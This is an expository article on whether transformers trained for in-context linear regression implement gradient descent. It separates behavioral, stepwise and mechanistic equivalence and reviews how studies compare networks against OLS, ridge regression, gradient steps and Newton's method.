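# Do transformers that match gradient descent run gradient descent? Behavioral and mechanistic equivalence

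## In-context regression and the claim that transformers run gradient descent

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It turns each item of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each position can take in information from other positions. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed. Large transformers can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3, for instance, can translate a new French word after being given several French words with their English translations. This improvement from examples in the input, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

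If the weights do not change, the learning has to happen in the forward pass, and researchers want to know what procedure the layers carry out. That question is hard to test for translation because nobody has a short list of procedures to compare the model against. It is much easier to test for linear regression, where the experimenter knows the true function and textbooks supply several methods for estimating it, with formulas for what each one predicts. Starting in 2022, several groups trained small transformers to do regression in context and found that the transformers' predictions came very close to those of the textbook methods. Some of these groups concluded that the networks internally run gradient descent. Engineers use this method to train neural networks by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error.

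### The experiment

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the experiment that the later papers adapted. It goes like this:

1. Draw a weight vector $w$ of 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. This is the hidden linear function for one task.
2. Draw inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a further input $x_{\text{query}}$ from the same distribution.
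3. Compute the labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$, without noise.
4. Give the transformer the sequence $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}}$ and read off one number, its prediction for $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction.
6. Repeat with fresh tasks (64 per step, for 500,000 steps), then freeze the network and test it on tasks it has never met.

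In practice, the network predicted every label in the sequence from the pairs before it, so a single sequence trained it to predict from one example, two examples and so on. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters.

The disputed claim concerns only in-context learning, not training. Training adjusts the network's 9.5 million parameters by gradient descent, which is undisputed because the experimenters wrote the training code. In-context learning happens afterwards, with those parameters frozen, when the network in effect has to estimate the 20 numbers in a new $w$ from the pairs in its prompt.

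Garg and colleagues found that the transformer computes its predictions from the examples rather than looking up the nearest weight vector memorized during training. Training included 32 million weight vectors, and the best of them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The transformer's error falls below 0.001 after 40 examples. It does about as well when trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5. These results do not show which computation it performs.

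### Least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step

Three formulas recur in this literature. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The inverse exists only if the examples cover all the dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and OLS then means the smallest of them, $X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$ on large weights, and this makes the matrix invertible in every case:

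$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, ridge regression turns into OLS.

Gradient descent gets at the answer by steps. Take the loss $L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. One step with step size $\eta$ replaces $w$ by $w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. Starting from $w = 0$, the first term in the bracket vanishes and what remains is

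$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i = \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top y, \qquad \hat y_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

All three estimates contain $X^\top y$. OLS and ridge regression multiply it by an inverse matrix, which corrects for inputs that happen to be larger in some directions than in others. The single gradient step multiplies it by a number, so it doesn't make this correction.

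In a one-dimensional example with inputs 1 and 2 and a true weight of 3, the labels are 3 and 6, so $X^\top X = 5$ and $X^\top y = 15$. OLS gives 15/5 = 3, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives 15/6 = 2.5. One gradient step gives $7.5\,\eta$, which is 1.5 for a step size of 0.2 and exactly 3 for a step size of 0.4. In one dimension, then, one step with the right step size matches OLS. In 20 dimensions with random inputs it generally can't, because a single step size would have to replace the matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and gradient descent needs many steps to get close.

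### From close predictions to gradient descent

Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with OLS and some simpler methods. On noiseless data, OLS has zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. One of the simpler methods estimated $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$. This has the form of one gradient step from zero with $\eta = 1$, though they did not present it that way. It did far worse than the transformer, so if this 12-layer network runs gradient descent, it takes more than that one step. Garg and colleagues claimed only that the network "encodes an effective learning algorithm", at least for data like the training data, and did not name the algorithm.

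In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) named candidate algorithms and began by proving two theorems about what transformers can compute. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on one example if its hidden size (the length of its internal vectors) grows in proportion to the dimension $d$. If its hidden size grows with $d^2$, it can also carry out one ridge regression update, using a formula that revises a matrix inverse for each new example instead of recomputing it from scratch. Stacking more layers gives more steps.

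Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on eight-dimensional problems and measured how far the transformers' predictions were from those of each method. A 16-layer network agreed closely with OLS for almost any number of examples, but when they added noise to the labels, ridge regression became the best match. The best match also depended on depth. Networks with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more to OLS. However, they note that one gradient step did not approximate the one-layer network well in absolute terms and was only the closest of the methods they compared. They also looked inside the network for quantities such as the estimated weight vector, but called that evidence preliminary. In the abstract, they suggest that such networks "may rediscover standard estimation algorithms".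 In the conclusion, they say that the networks "empirically implement this range of algorithms", which is a much stronger claim than a comparison of predictions can support.

The strongest version of the claim came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their argument starts from a simplified attention layer. In ordinary self-attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector $e_j$ by learned matrices to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It scores every key against the query by a dot product, passes the scores through a softmax (a function that turns them into positive weights summing to one), and adds the weighted sum of the values to $e_j$. Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights:

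$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j)$$

where $P$ is another learned matrix. Compare the sum with the one-step prediction above, $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$. With the label as the value, the example's input as the key and the query input as the query, the two are the same expression up to a constant. One linear attention layer with suitable weights therefore computes one gradient step from zero.

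Their regression tasks had ten-dimensional inputs, ten examples and no noise, and each token held an input and its label. They reported that a single linear layer trained on such tasks ends up with approximately the weights of their construction. From this and related experiments, they hypothesized more generally that when transformers are trained to predict the next item, in-context learning in the forward pass "is implemented by gradient-based optimization" of a loss built from the examples. They also wrote that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that are themselves optimizers.

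The hypothesis goes well beyond the experiments, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. They expected results on linear attention to "only explain a limited part of a complex process". A second gap is not apparent from the title. Trained networks with several layers generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. To match them, the group had to add GD++, a variant that also transforms the input data at each step. So even in the paper that did most to spread the phrase, "gradient descent" covers more than one candidate algorithm (a named procedure proposed as the one that the network runs).

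### What a construction proves

The theorems in these papers prove that there are weights with which a transformer computes a given algorithm. Training finds some weights with low error, but nothing in the theorems connects those weights with the ones in the proofs. Akyürek and colleagues describe their results as bounds on the transformer size that suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm, and add that trained networks "might implement other learning algorithms". Their two theorems show that a sufficiently large transformer can run gradient descent and can also run ridge updates, so the fact that it can run one of them is no reason to prefer that one as an account of what it does.

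In one of their experiments, the trained networks seem to differ from the construction. The ridge construction needs room for a $d$-by-$d$ matrix, which has 64 entries when $d$ is 8 and 256 when $d$ is 16. Yet trained networks came close to ridge-like predictions with hidden sizes of only 16 and 32. Akyürek and colleagues infer that training finds more compact solutions than their own. Those networks may still run some form of ridge regression, but probably not the one in the proof.

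Constructions are still useful because they show that a transformer of realistic size can run a learning algorithm in one pass. Proofs that a network cannot compute something are stronger evidence, because they rule out a candidate algorithm. For instance, a single linear attention layer only adds up products of its inputs, so it cannot compute the matrix inverse in the OLS formula, whatever its weights.

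Von Oswald and colleagues recognized the difference. They claimed in one section title that linear self-attention "can" emulate gradient descent and in the next that trained transformers "do" mimic it. They criticized the construction of Akyürek and colleagues because training might never find it. They also conceded that when two models make similar predictions, "the underlying algorithms could still be different", and gave this as their reason for comparing weights as well.

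### Three things that "runs gradient descent" can mean

Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, both turn the list 5, 2, 4, 1 into 1, 2, 4, 5, but by different steps. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, as many people do with a hand of cards. Merge sort orders small groups and then merges them into larger ones. Both methods also sort every other list correctly, so comparing their final lists cannot distinguish them.

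The intermediate lists can distinguish insertion sort from merge sort. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, insertion sort produces 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1, then the sorted list. Merge sort also produces 2, 5, 4, 1 first, but its next list is 2, 5, 1, 4, followed by the sorted list.

A machine could show the successive lists of insertion sort on a screen while a separate circuit does the actual sorting. An observer who only watched the screen would wrongly conclude that the machine runs insertion sort. To test this, the observer has to change the displayed list partway through, for example by swapping the 2 and the 4 in 2, 4, 5, 1 just before the last step. Insertion sort never reorders items it has already placed, so a machine that runs it should now return 1, 4, 2, 5, a predictable error. The machine with the separate circuit still returns 1, 2, 4, 5.

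A transformer can be equivalent to a candidate algorithm in three senses, each stronger than the last. Behavioral equivalence means that the two give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, exactly or within a stated error. Stepwise equivalence means that the network's layers also match the algorithm's steps in order. For gradient descent, the estimate after the first layer should match $w_1$, the estimate after the second should match $w_2$, and so on. Mechanistic equivalence means that the network's internal states play the causal roles of the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

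If an experimenter adds a vector $\delta$ to the weight estimate partway through gradient descent, the next step computes its gradient from the altered estimate and turns the disturbance into $(I - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top X)\,\delta$. With a small enough step size, the disturbance should shrink in the directions the examples cover and persist in the other directions.

Cognitive science had a version of this distinction long before transformers, because psychologists face the same difficulty with computer models of human thought. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) discussed weak and strong equivalence in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. In *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) defined weak equivalence as having the same input-output behavior and tied strong equivalence to using the same algorithm. His examples included merge sort and insertion sort. He admitted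 that computer science had no well-developed theory of when two algorithms count as the same.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states also match one to one, with the same transitions between them. His example is a program that ends by adding $n$ and another that ends by adding $2n - n$, which always produce the same output but go through different intermediate states. There is no limit to such variants, so indefinitely many algorithms are always consistent with the same outputs.

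Behavioral equivalence requires weak equivalence. Strong equivalence covers both of the other claims, but the distinction between them matters for neural networks because a network can contain a value that matches the algorithm's without using it, as the machine with the screen does.

Buller uses a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966 to argue against favoring the simplest algorithm by default. People saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference, which suggests that they searched the whole list even after finding the digit. Evolution produced this wasteful procedure, and training a network by gradient descent doesn't obviously guarantee an efficient one either.

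Sternberg's result also illustrates Pylyshyn's point that behavior can separate two models with the same outputs. Reaction times are behavior that bears on how a person reaches an answer, because two algorithms that always give the same answer can differ in how their running time depends on the input. Transformers don't provide this kind of evidence, since a forward pass goes through the same layers whatever numbers the prompt contains. But experimenters can record and overwrite any intermediate state of a network, which Sternberg could not do with his subjects.

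## Why different procedures give nearly the same predictions

The networks in the last section were all trained to minimize the squared error of the predicted label, averaged over random tasks. There is a statistical formula for the best possible prediction under this objective. A network that trains well should make nearly that prediction, whatever its layers do.

### The best prediction is ridge regression

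Take a fixed prompt $P$, made of some examples and a query. Many weight vectors could have produced it, so the query's label $y$ is uncertain. Write $m(P)$ for the average of $y$ over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. If a network predicts $f(P)$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(P)-y)^2 \mid P\big] = \big(f(P)-m(P)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid P)$$

The variance is the same for every network, so the best prediction is $m(P)$. For example, if the labels 2 and 4 are equally likely, predicting 3 gives an average squared error of 1, while predicting 2 gives 2. The formula also shows that a network's loss above the minimum equals its average squared distance from $m(P)$. Any network with close to the minimum loss must therefore give predictions close to $m(P)$.

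When the tasks are Gaussian, $m(P)$ is the ridge prediction. Suppose that each entry of $w$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and that the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $w$ given the examples is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|y-Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The most probable $w$ minimizes $\|y-Xw\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2$, which is the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The distribution of $w$ given the data is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, and the ridge weights predict the average label. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the ridge estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is best if the noise and the weight have equal variance. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and the best prediction becomes the OLS prediction.

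This explains much of what Akyürek and colleagues observed. They varied the noise and the variance of the weights, and in every combination the ridge penalty that best matched the transformer's predictions was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. With no noise and fewer examples than dimensions, the transformer's predictions matched those of the smallest weight vector that fits the examples. Other vectors fit the examples equally well, but the smallest is the most probable because the weights in training were drawn from a Gaussian centered on zero.

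Agreement with ridge regression is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. A network that inverted a matrix and one that took a thousand small gradient steps would both move toward the ridge prediction as their training loss fell. Agreement does test whether a network was large enough and trained long enough. Some networks fail this test, such as the one-layer networks of Akyürek and colleagues, which were far from the optimum.

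In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression tasks whose weights were drawn from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more very large ones than a Gaussian does. Ridge regression is optimal when the weights are Gaussian, but not for these tasks. Given enough different training tasks, the transformers learned the predictor that is optimal for Laplace weights, just as they learned ridge regression for Gaussian ones. So transformers match ridge regression in the usual experiments largely because the experimenters chose Gaussian weights.

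### With few training tasks, the best prediction is different

The derivation above assumes that every training sequence comes with a fresh weight vector. The main experiments of Raventós and colleagues drop this assumption. They drew $M$ weight vectors once, from a Gaussian, and built all the training sequences from those. The average label is then an average over $M$ possibilities, and the best weight estimate is

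$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The memorizing estimate averages the training tasks' weight vectors, weighting each by the likelihood it gives the examples. Suppose there are only two training tasks, with scalar weights 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. After the single example $x = 1$, $y = 2.5$, the weight 3 is about 55 times as probable as the weight 1, so the estimate is 2.96. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25, which corresponds to weights of variance 1, gives 2.0. On a new task with true weight 2.2, further examples would move the memorizing estimate toward 3, the nearest training weight, while ridge regression would approach 2.2.

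Raventós and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on eight-dimensional tasks with 16 pairs per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to that of the memorizing estimate, and it did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorizing estimate does. Training on more sequences per task made the transformer less like ridge regression below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above that threshold it became more like ridge regression, although the memorizing estimate would have given a lower training loss.

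Above the threshold, the network approaches ridge regression even though ridge regression does not minimize the training loss, so loss minimization alone does not explain the result. One possible explanation is that the network memorizes the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training vector in the memorizing estimate with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version. They suggest that training is inherently biased toward the more general solution. The threshold depends on the setup. It roughly doubled each time they doubled the dimension (from 8 to 16 to 32), fell when they penalized large network weights during training, and was only about $2^{11.5}$ in a 4-layer network.

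Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to explain the preference by modeling the transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing prediction and the ridge prediction. The weights depend on a tradeoff between training loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, which counts for more as training goes on. But it is more complex, because it needs a table of all the training tasks, whereas ridge regression needs a few lines of code. Wurgaft and colleagues measured complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard compression programs, then fitted the formula's three free parameters to the outputs of trained transformers. In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average, including predictions at many stages of training.

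Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with many tasks. According to their model, long enough training should slowly push the network toward memorizing even at high task diversity, and they report such a drift. The runs they show come from a simpler problem, in which the network estimates the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. Their experiments also stopped at 4,096 tasks, well below the threshold for the 8-layer network of Raventós and colleagues. So the drift doesn't settle what happens in regression with tens of thousands of tasks.

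Wurgaft and colleagues' formula contains no layers, no attention and no account of how a network would compute a ridge prediction. If it can still reproduce the outputs this well, the outputs carry little information about the mechanism that produced them.

### How much of the OLS solution each method recovers

The training objective explains why networks come close to ridge regression, but not why gradient descent does too. Gradient descent's closeness to ridge regression makes the two methods hard to tell apart, and comparing them one direction at a time helps explain it.

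The matrix $H = X^\top X/n$ describes how the inputs vary. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $s$ of a direction $v$ is the average of $(v^\top x_i)^2$ over the examples. When $s$ is large, the inputs vary a lot along $v$, so the examples give a lot of information about the weight in that direction. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) uses the fact that ridge regression and gradient descent both shrink the OLS solution in each of these directions by a factor that depends only on $s$.

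For gradient descent the factor takes two lines to derive. Let $c$ be the coefficient of the OLS solution along $v$ and $a_k$ the coefficient after $k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, with $a_0 = 0$. Each step adds $\eta s\,(c - a_k)$, so the remaining gap $c - a_k$ shrinks by the factor $1 - \eta s$. After $k$ steps,

$$a_k = \big(1 - (1-\eta s)^k\big)\,c$$

For ridge regression, the same calculation gives

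$$a_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,c$$

In the rest of this section, $\lambda$ is the penalty per example, which is the earlier ridge formula's $\lambda$ divided by $n$. For Gaussian tasks its best value is $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. In the setup of Raventós and colleagues with fresh Gaussian tasks, it would be about 0.017 after 15 examples, and the ridge coefficient would then be 98% of the OLS coefficient in a direction with $s = 1$.

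OLS recovers the fraction 1 wherever $s$ is above zero. In directions that the examples don't cover, $s$ is zero and all three methods leave the coefficient at zero, so they agree exactly there whether or not they work in similar ways.

The prediction for a query is the sum, over all directions, of the recovered coefficient times the query's component in that direction. Two methods that recover the same fraction of the coefficient in each direction therefore make the same prediction for every query. Methods that recover similar fractions make similar predictions unless the query has an unusually large component in a direction where the fractions differ.

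### Newton's method can match gradient descent exactly

Iterative Newton looks quite unlike gradient descent. It keeps a running estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $H$ and improves it by

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k H M_k$$

If $H$ is the single number 0.8 and the first guess for its inverse is 1, the next guesses are 1.2 and 1.248, and the true inverse is 1.25. The weight estimate at each stage is $M_k X^\top y/n$. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes this method as a rival to gradient descent because the layers of the trained transformers seem to make progress at a similar rate.

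Start Newton's method from $M_0 = \eta I$. Then $k$ iterations give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$. To prove it, define the error of the inverse as $R_k = I - M_k H$. Substituting the update rule gives

$$R_{k+1} = I - 2M_kH + M_kHM_kH = (I - M_kH)^2 = R_k^2$$

So each iteration squares the error. Since $R_0 = I - \eta H$, it follows that $R_k = (I-\eta H)^{2^k}$. The OLS solution satisfies $X^\top y/n = H\hat w_{\text{OLS}}$, so Newton's weights after $k$ iterations are

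$$M_k H\,\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (I - R_k)\,\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = \big(I - (I-\eta H)^{2^k}\big)\,\hat w_{\text{OLS}}$$

In each direction this is the fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^{2^k}$, the gradient descent formula with $2^k$ steps.

The proof holds for any inputs, labels and step size, so ten Newton iterations and 1,024 gradient steps give the same prediction for every possible prompt, and shifting the test inputs can't distinguish them. The procedures still differ in how they reach that prediction. Newton's method multiplies matrices and produces only gradient estimates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, while gradient descent updates a vector and produces every estimate. Telling them apart therefore requires looking at intermediate states or arguing from the number of layers. At one iteration per layer, a 12-layer network has room for ten Newton iterations but not for 1,024 gradient steps.

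The exact match with plain gradient descent depends on the starting guess. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $H$ instead of a multiple of the identity. The error still squares at each iteration, but the recovered fraction becomes $1-(1-\alpha s^2)^{2^k}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Plain gradient descent doesn't produce this fraction, but preconditioned gradient descent does. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix before the step. With $\alpha H$ as the matrix, $2^k$ steps again reproduce $k$ Newton iterations exactly. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found another variant of gradient descent that can mimic Iterative Newton and converge as fast. If "gradient descent" may include such variants, we can't tell it apart from Newton's method by the outputs.

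### An easy case and a hard case

Ridge regression never matches gradient descent so exactly, but on many problems the difference is tiny. The table gives the fraction of the OLS coefficient that each method recovers on two regression problems in two dimensions, both with a step size of 1 and a ridge penalty of 0.04.

| Method | Easy problem, $s=1.2$ | Easy problem, $s=0.8$ | Hard problem, $s=1$ | Hard problem, $s=0.01$ |
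|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gradient steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.020 |
| One Newton iteration | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Ridge regression | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the easy problem, gradient descent and ridge regression differ by less than 0.01 in both directions. If both OLS coefficients are 1 and the query is standard Gaussian, the mean squared difference between their predictions is about 0.0001, while the labels have a variance of 2. A small error in the network's arithmetic would hide this difference.

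On the hard problem, the three methods disagree sharply in the direction where the inputs barely vary. Gradient descent has barely begun to fit the coefficient there, ridge regression shrinks it most of the way to zero because the penalty outweighs the evidence, and OLS fits it fully. With a step size of 1, gradient descent needs 321 steps to recover 96% of that coefficient, while Newton's method needs nine iterations. This gap depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 1.5 for the easy problem and 100 for the hard one. As Fu and colleagues explain, the number of gradient steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton iterations grows only with its logarithm.

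Even on the hard problem, the procedures can give similar predictions if the query comes from the same distribution as the examples. The query then also barely varies in the weak direction, so a wrong coefficient there has little effect. If both OLS coefficients were 1, the mean squared difference between two gradient steps and OLS would be about 0.01, roughly 1% of the variance of the labels. But for a query of length 1 pointing in the weak direction, the predictions would be 0.02, 0.2 and 1.

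Standard Gaussian inputs resemble the easy problem when there are many examples. Each diagonal entry of $H$ is an average of $n$ squares with mean 1, and each off-diagonal entry is an average of $n$ products with mean 0. As $n$ grows, these averages approach their means, so $H$ approaches the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues approach 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory describes how fast this happens. For large problems with $d$ dimensions, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. With 20 dimensions and 2,000 examples, this range is 0.81 to 1.21, and two gradient steps of a suitable size recover at least 96% of the OLS solution in every direction.

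The published experiments use far fewer examples. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, as in the work of Garg and colleagues, the range is roughly 0.09 to 2.9. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size then needs about 55 steps to recover 96% in every direction, and Newton's method needs six iterations. With as many examples as dimensions, as in the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, the range extends down to zero. Prompts like these can rule out methods that take only one or two plain gradient steps, such as the one-step average that Garg and colleagues tried, but they don't show whether a network that comes close to OLS uses many gradient steps, a few Newton iterations or a direct solution.

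### Stopping early is much like adding a penalty

When the labels are noisy, running gradient descent to the end fits the noise, because it arrives at OLS. Stopping early leaves the directions with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, and ridge regression shrinks those same directions most. Ali and colleagues worked out how close the two approaches are for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small and numerous. Along a direction with eigenvalue $s$, gradient flow started from zero recovers the fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ of the OLS solution after time $t$ (the number of steps times their size). Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda = 1/t$ recovers $ts/(1+ts)$.

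Both fractions rise from 0 to 1 as $ts$ grows, and both are close to $ts$ when it is small. No choice of penalty makes them equal for all eigenvalues at once, but at $\lambda = 1/t$, gradient flow always recovers at least as much as ridge regression and at most 1.2985 times as much. The ratio is largest near $ts = 1.8$, where the fractions are about 0.83 and 0.64.

Ali and colleagues used this to bound risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true weights. Part of the risk comes from shrinking the true weights too much, and gradient flow does no worse than ridge regression on this part because it shrinks less. The rest comes from fitting noise and grows with the square of the recovered fraction. The risk of gradient flow is therefore at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times that of ridge regression, at every stopping time and for any inputs and any true weights. For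 the error on new inputs, they proved the same bound only on average over randomly drawn true weights.

The factor of 1.69 is a worst case for one fixed pairing of penalty and stopping time. If each method uses its own best setting, and the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. It can't fall below 1 because ridge regression with the right penalty is optimal. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the ratio at the best settings was 1.0036.

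With Gaussian weights and noise, this ratio also measures how far apart the two estimates are. A method's excess risk over the optimum equals its average squared distance from the optimal estimate, by the same argument as for the training loss. In the simulation, the squared distance between gradient flow and ridge regression was therefore 0.36% of that between ridge regression and the true weights. The square root of 0.36% is 6%, so the two estimates were typically about 17 times closer to each other than to the true weights.

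Ali and colleagues also proved that if the step size is below $1/s$ for the largest eigenvalue $s$, the weights after $k$ gradient steps are the exact solution of a least squares problem with a penalty. Unlike the penalty in ordinary ridge regression, this one is heavier in directions where the inputs vary less. For two steps of size 0.5 on the hard problem above, it is 0.33 in the strong direction and 0.99 in the weak one. A network that solved this penalized problem directly, without taking any gradient steps, would give the same predictions as gradient descent on those examples.

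## How agreement is scored and what the scores leave open

A trained network never matches a candidate algorithm's formula exactly, so researchers have to choose a measure of closeness, and that choice can change which candidate scores as the closest match.

### Squared differences in predictions

Akyürek and colleagues mainly use the squared prediction difference (SPD). They give the network $T$ and a candidate algorithm $A$ the same examples $D$ and the same query $x$, square the difference between the two predictions, and average over random prompts:

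$$\mathrm{SPD}(T,A)=\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[(T(D,x)-A(D,x))^2\big]$$

They then normalize the score for the dimension. If the labels have a variance of 1, a score of 0.01 means the predictions typically differ by a tenth of the labels' standard deviation.

In a search over depth, width and number of attention heads, the network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four heads. On eight-dimensional problems without noise, its SPD from OLS was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. It was clearly further from the other candidates, which were ridge regression with several penalties, one gradient step on all the examples, one pass of stochastic gradient descent (a step on each example in turn), and two methods that average the labels of the three nearest examples.

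This result tells us less about the algorithm than it seems to, because the SPD from OLS measures the network's excess loss. As the last section showed, a network's loss above the minimum equals its average squared distance from the best possible prediction, which for these tasks is OLS. In the noisy experiments, the best prediction is ridge regression with the penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the SPD from ridge regression also measures excess loss.

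A good score against OLS also largely fixes the scores against the other methods, because the square root of SPD behaves like a distance. If the network is within 0.1 of OLS and another method is 0.5 from OLS, the network is between 0.4 and 0.6 from that method. So most of the comparison follows from how the textbook methods differ from each other, which anyone could compute without training a network.

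Shallow networks are more informative because they fall short of the optimum, which can happen in many ways. Akyürek and colleagues found the shift with depth, from one gradient step to ridge regression to OLS, on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. They found a similar progression when they widened the network on 16-dimensional problems, and they call these changes algorithmic phase transitions. But these problems had no noise, so a ridge penalty only makes the predictions worse, and a network that resembles ridge regression here shrinks its estimates too much. A few gradient steps have nearly the same effect. The "ridge" networks might therefore have matched gradient descent with several steps on the full set of examples just as well, but the paper didn't include it among the candidates.

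### Weight vectors fitted to the outputs

Akyürek and colleagues also compare weight vectors, although the network never reports one. They hold the examples fixed, ask the network for predictions on many extra queries $x'_i$, and fit a linear function to the answers:

$$\hat w_T=\arg\min_w \sum_i \big(T(D,x'_i)-w^\top x'_i\big)^2$$

The implicit linear weight difference (ILWD) is the average of $\|\hat w_T-\hat w_A\|^2$. It too was below 0.01 for OLS after normalization.

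This is hardly a second piece of evidence. The entries of their queries are independent with variance 1, so two linear predictors with weights $\hat w_T$ and $\hat w_A$ have an average squared difference in predictions of exactly $\|\hat w_T-\hat w_A\|^2$. If the network isn't linear in the query, its prediction is $\hat w_T^\top x + r(x)$, where the remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{SPD}=\mathrm{ILWD}+\mathbb{E}[r(x)^2]$$

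up to sampling error in the fit. The only thing ILWD adds is a way to measure how far the network is from being linear in the query.

A fitted or "induced" weight vector is behavioral evidence, like the predictions it comes from, and doesn't show that the network stores such a vector. The fitting procedure returns one for any predictor, including nearest-neighbor methods, which keep only the examples. When a linear attention layer computes one gradient step as described in the first section, it never forms the vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$, because it multiplies each input by the query before summing. Fitting a line to the layer's outputs still recovers that vector exactly, up to the step size.

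### Sensitivity to the query

Von Oswald and colleagues obtain the weights by differentiating the prediction with respect to the query. This derivative, called the sensitivity, measures how much the output changes when each entry of the query changes slightly. For a linear predictor $w^\top x$, the sensitivity is $w$. An experimenter could estimate it by slightly changing the query and recording the outputs, although it looks more like an internal quantity than a prediction does.

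Three scores measure agreement, each averaged over 10,000 fresh tasks: the distance between the two predictions, the distance between the two sensitivities, and the cosine similarity of the sensitivities. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It ignores length, so in the one-dimensional example from the first section, the ridge weight of 2.5 and the OLS weight of 3 have a cosine of 1.

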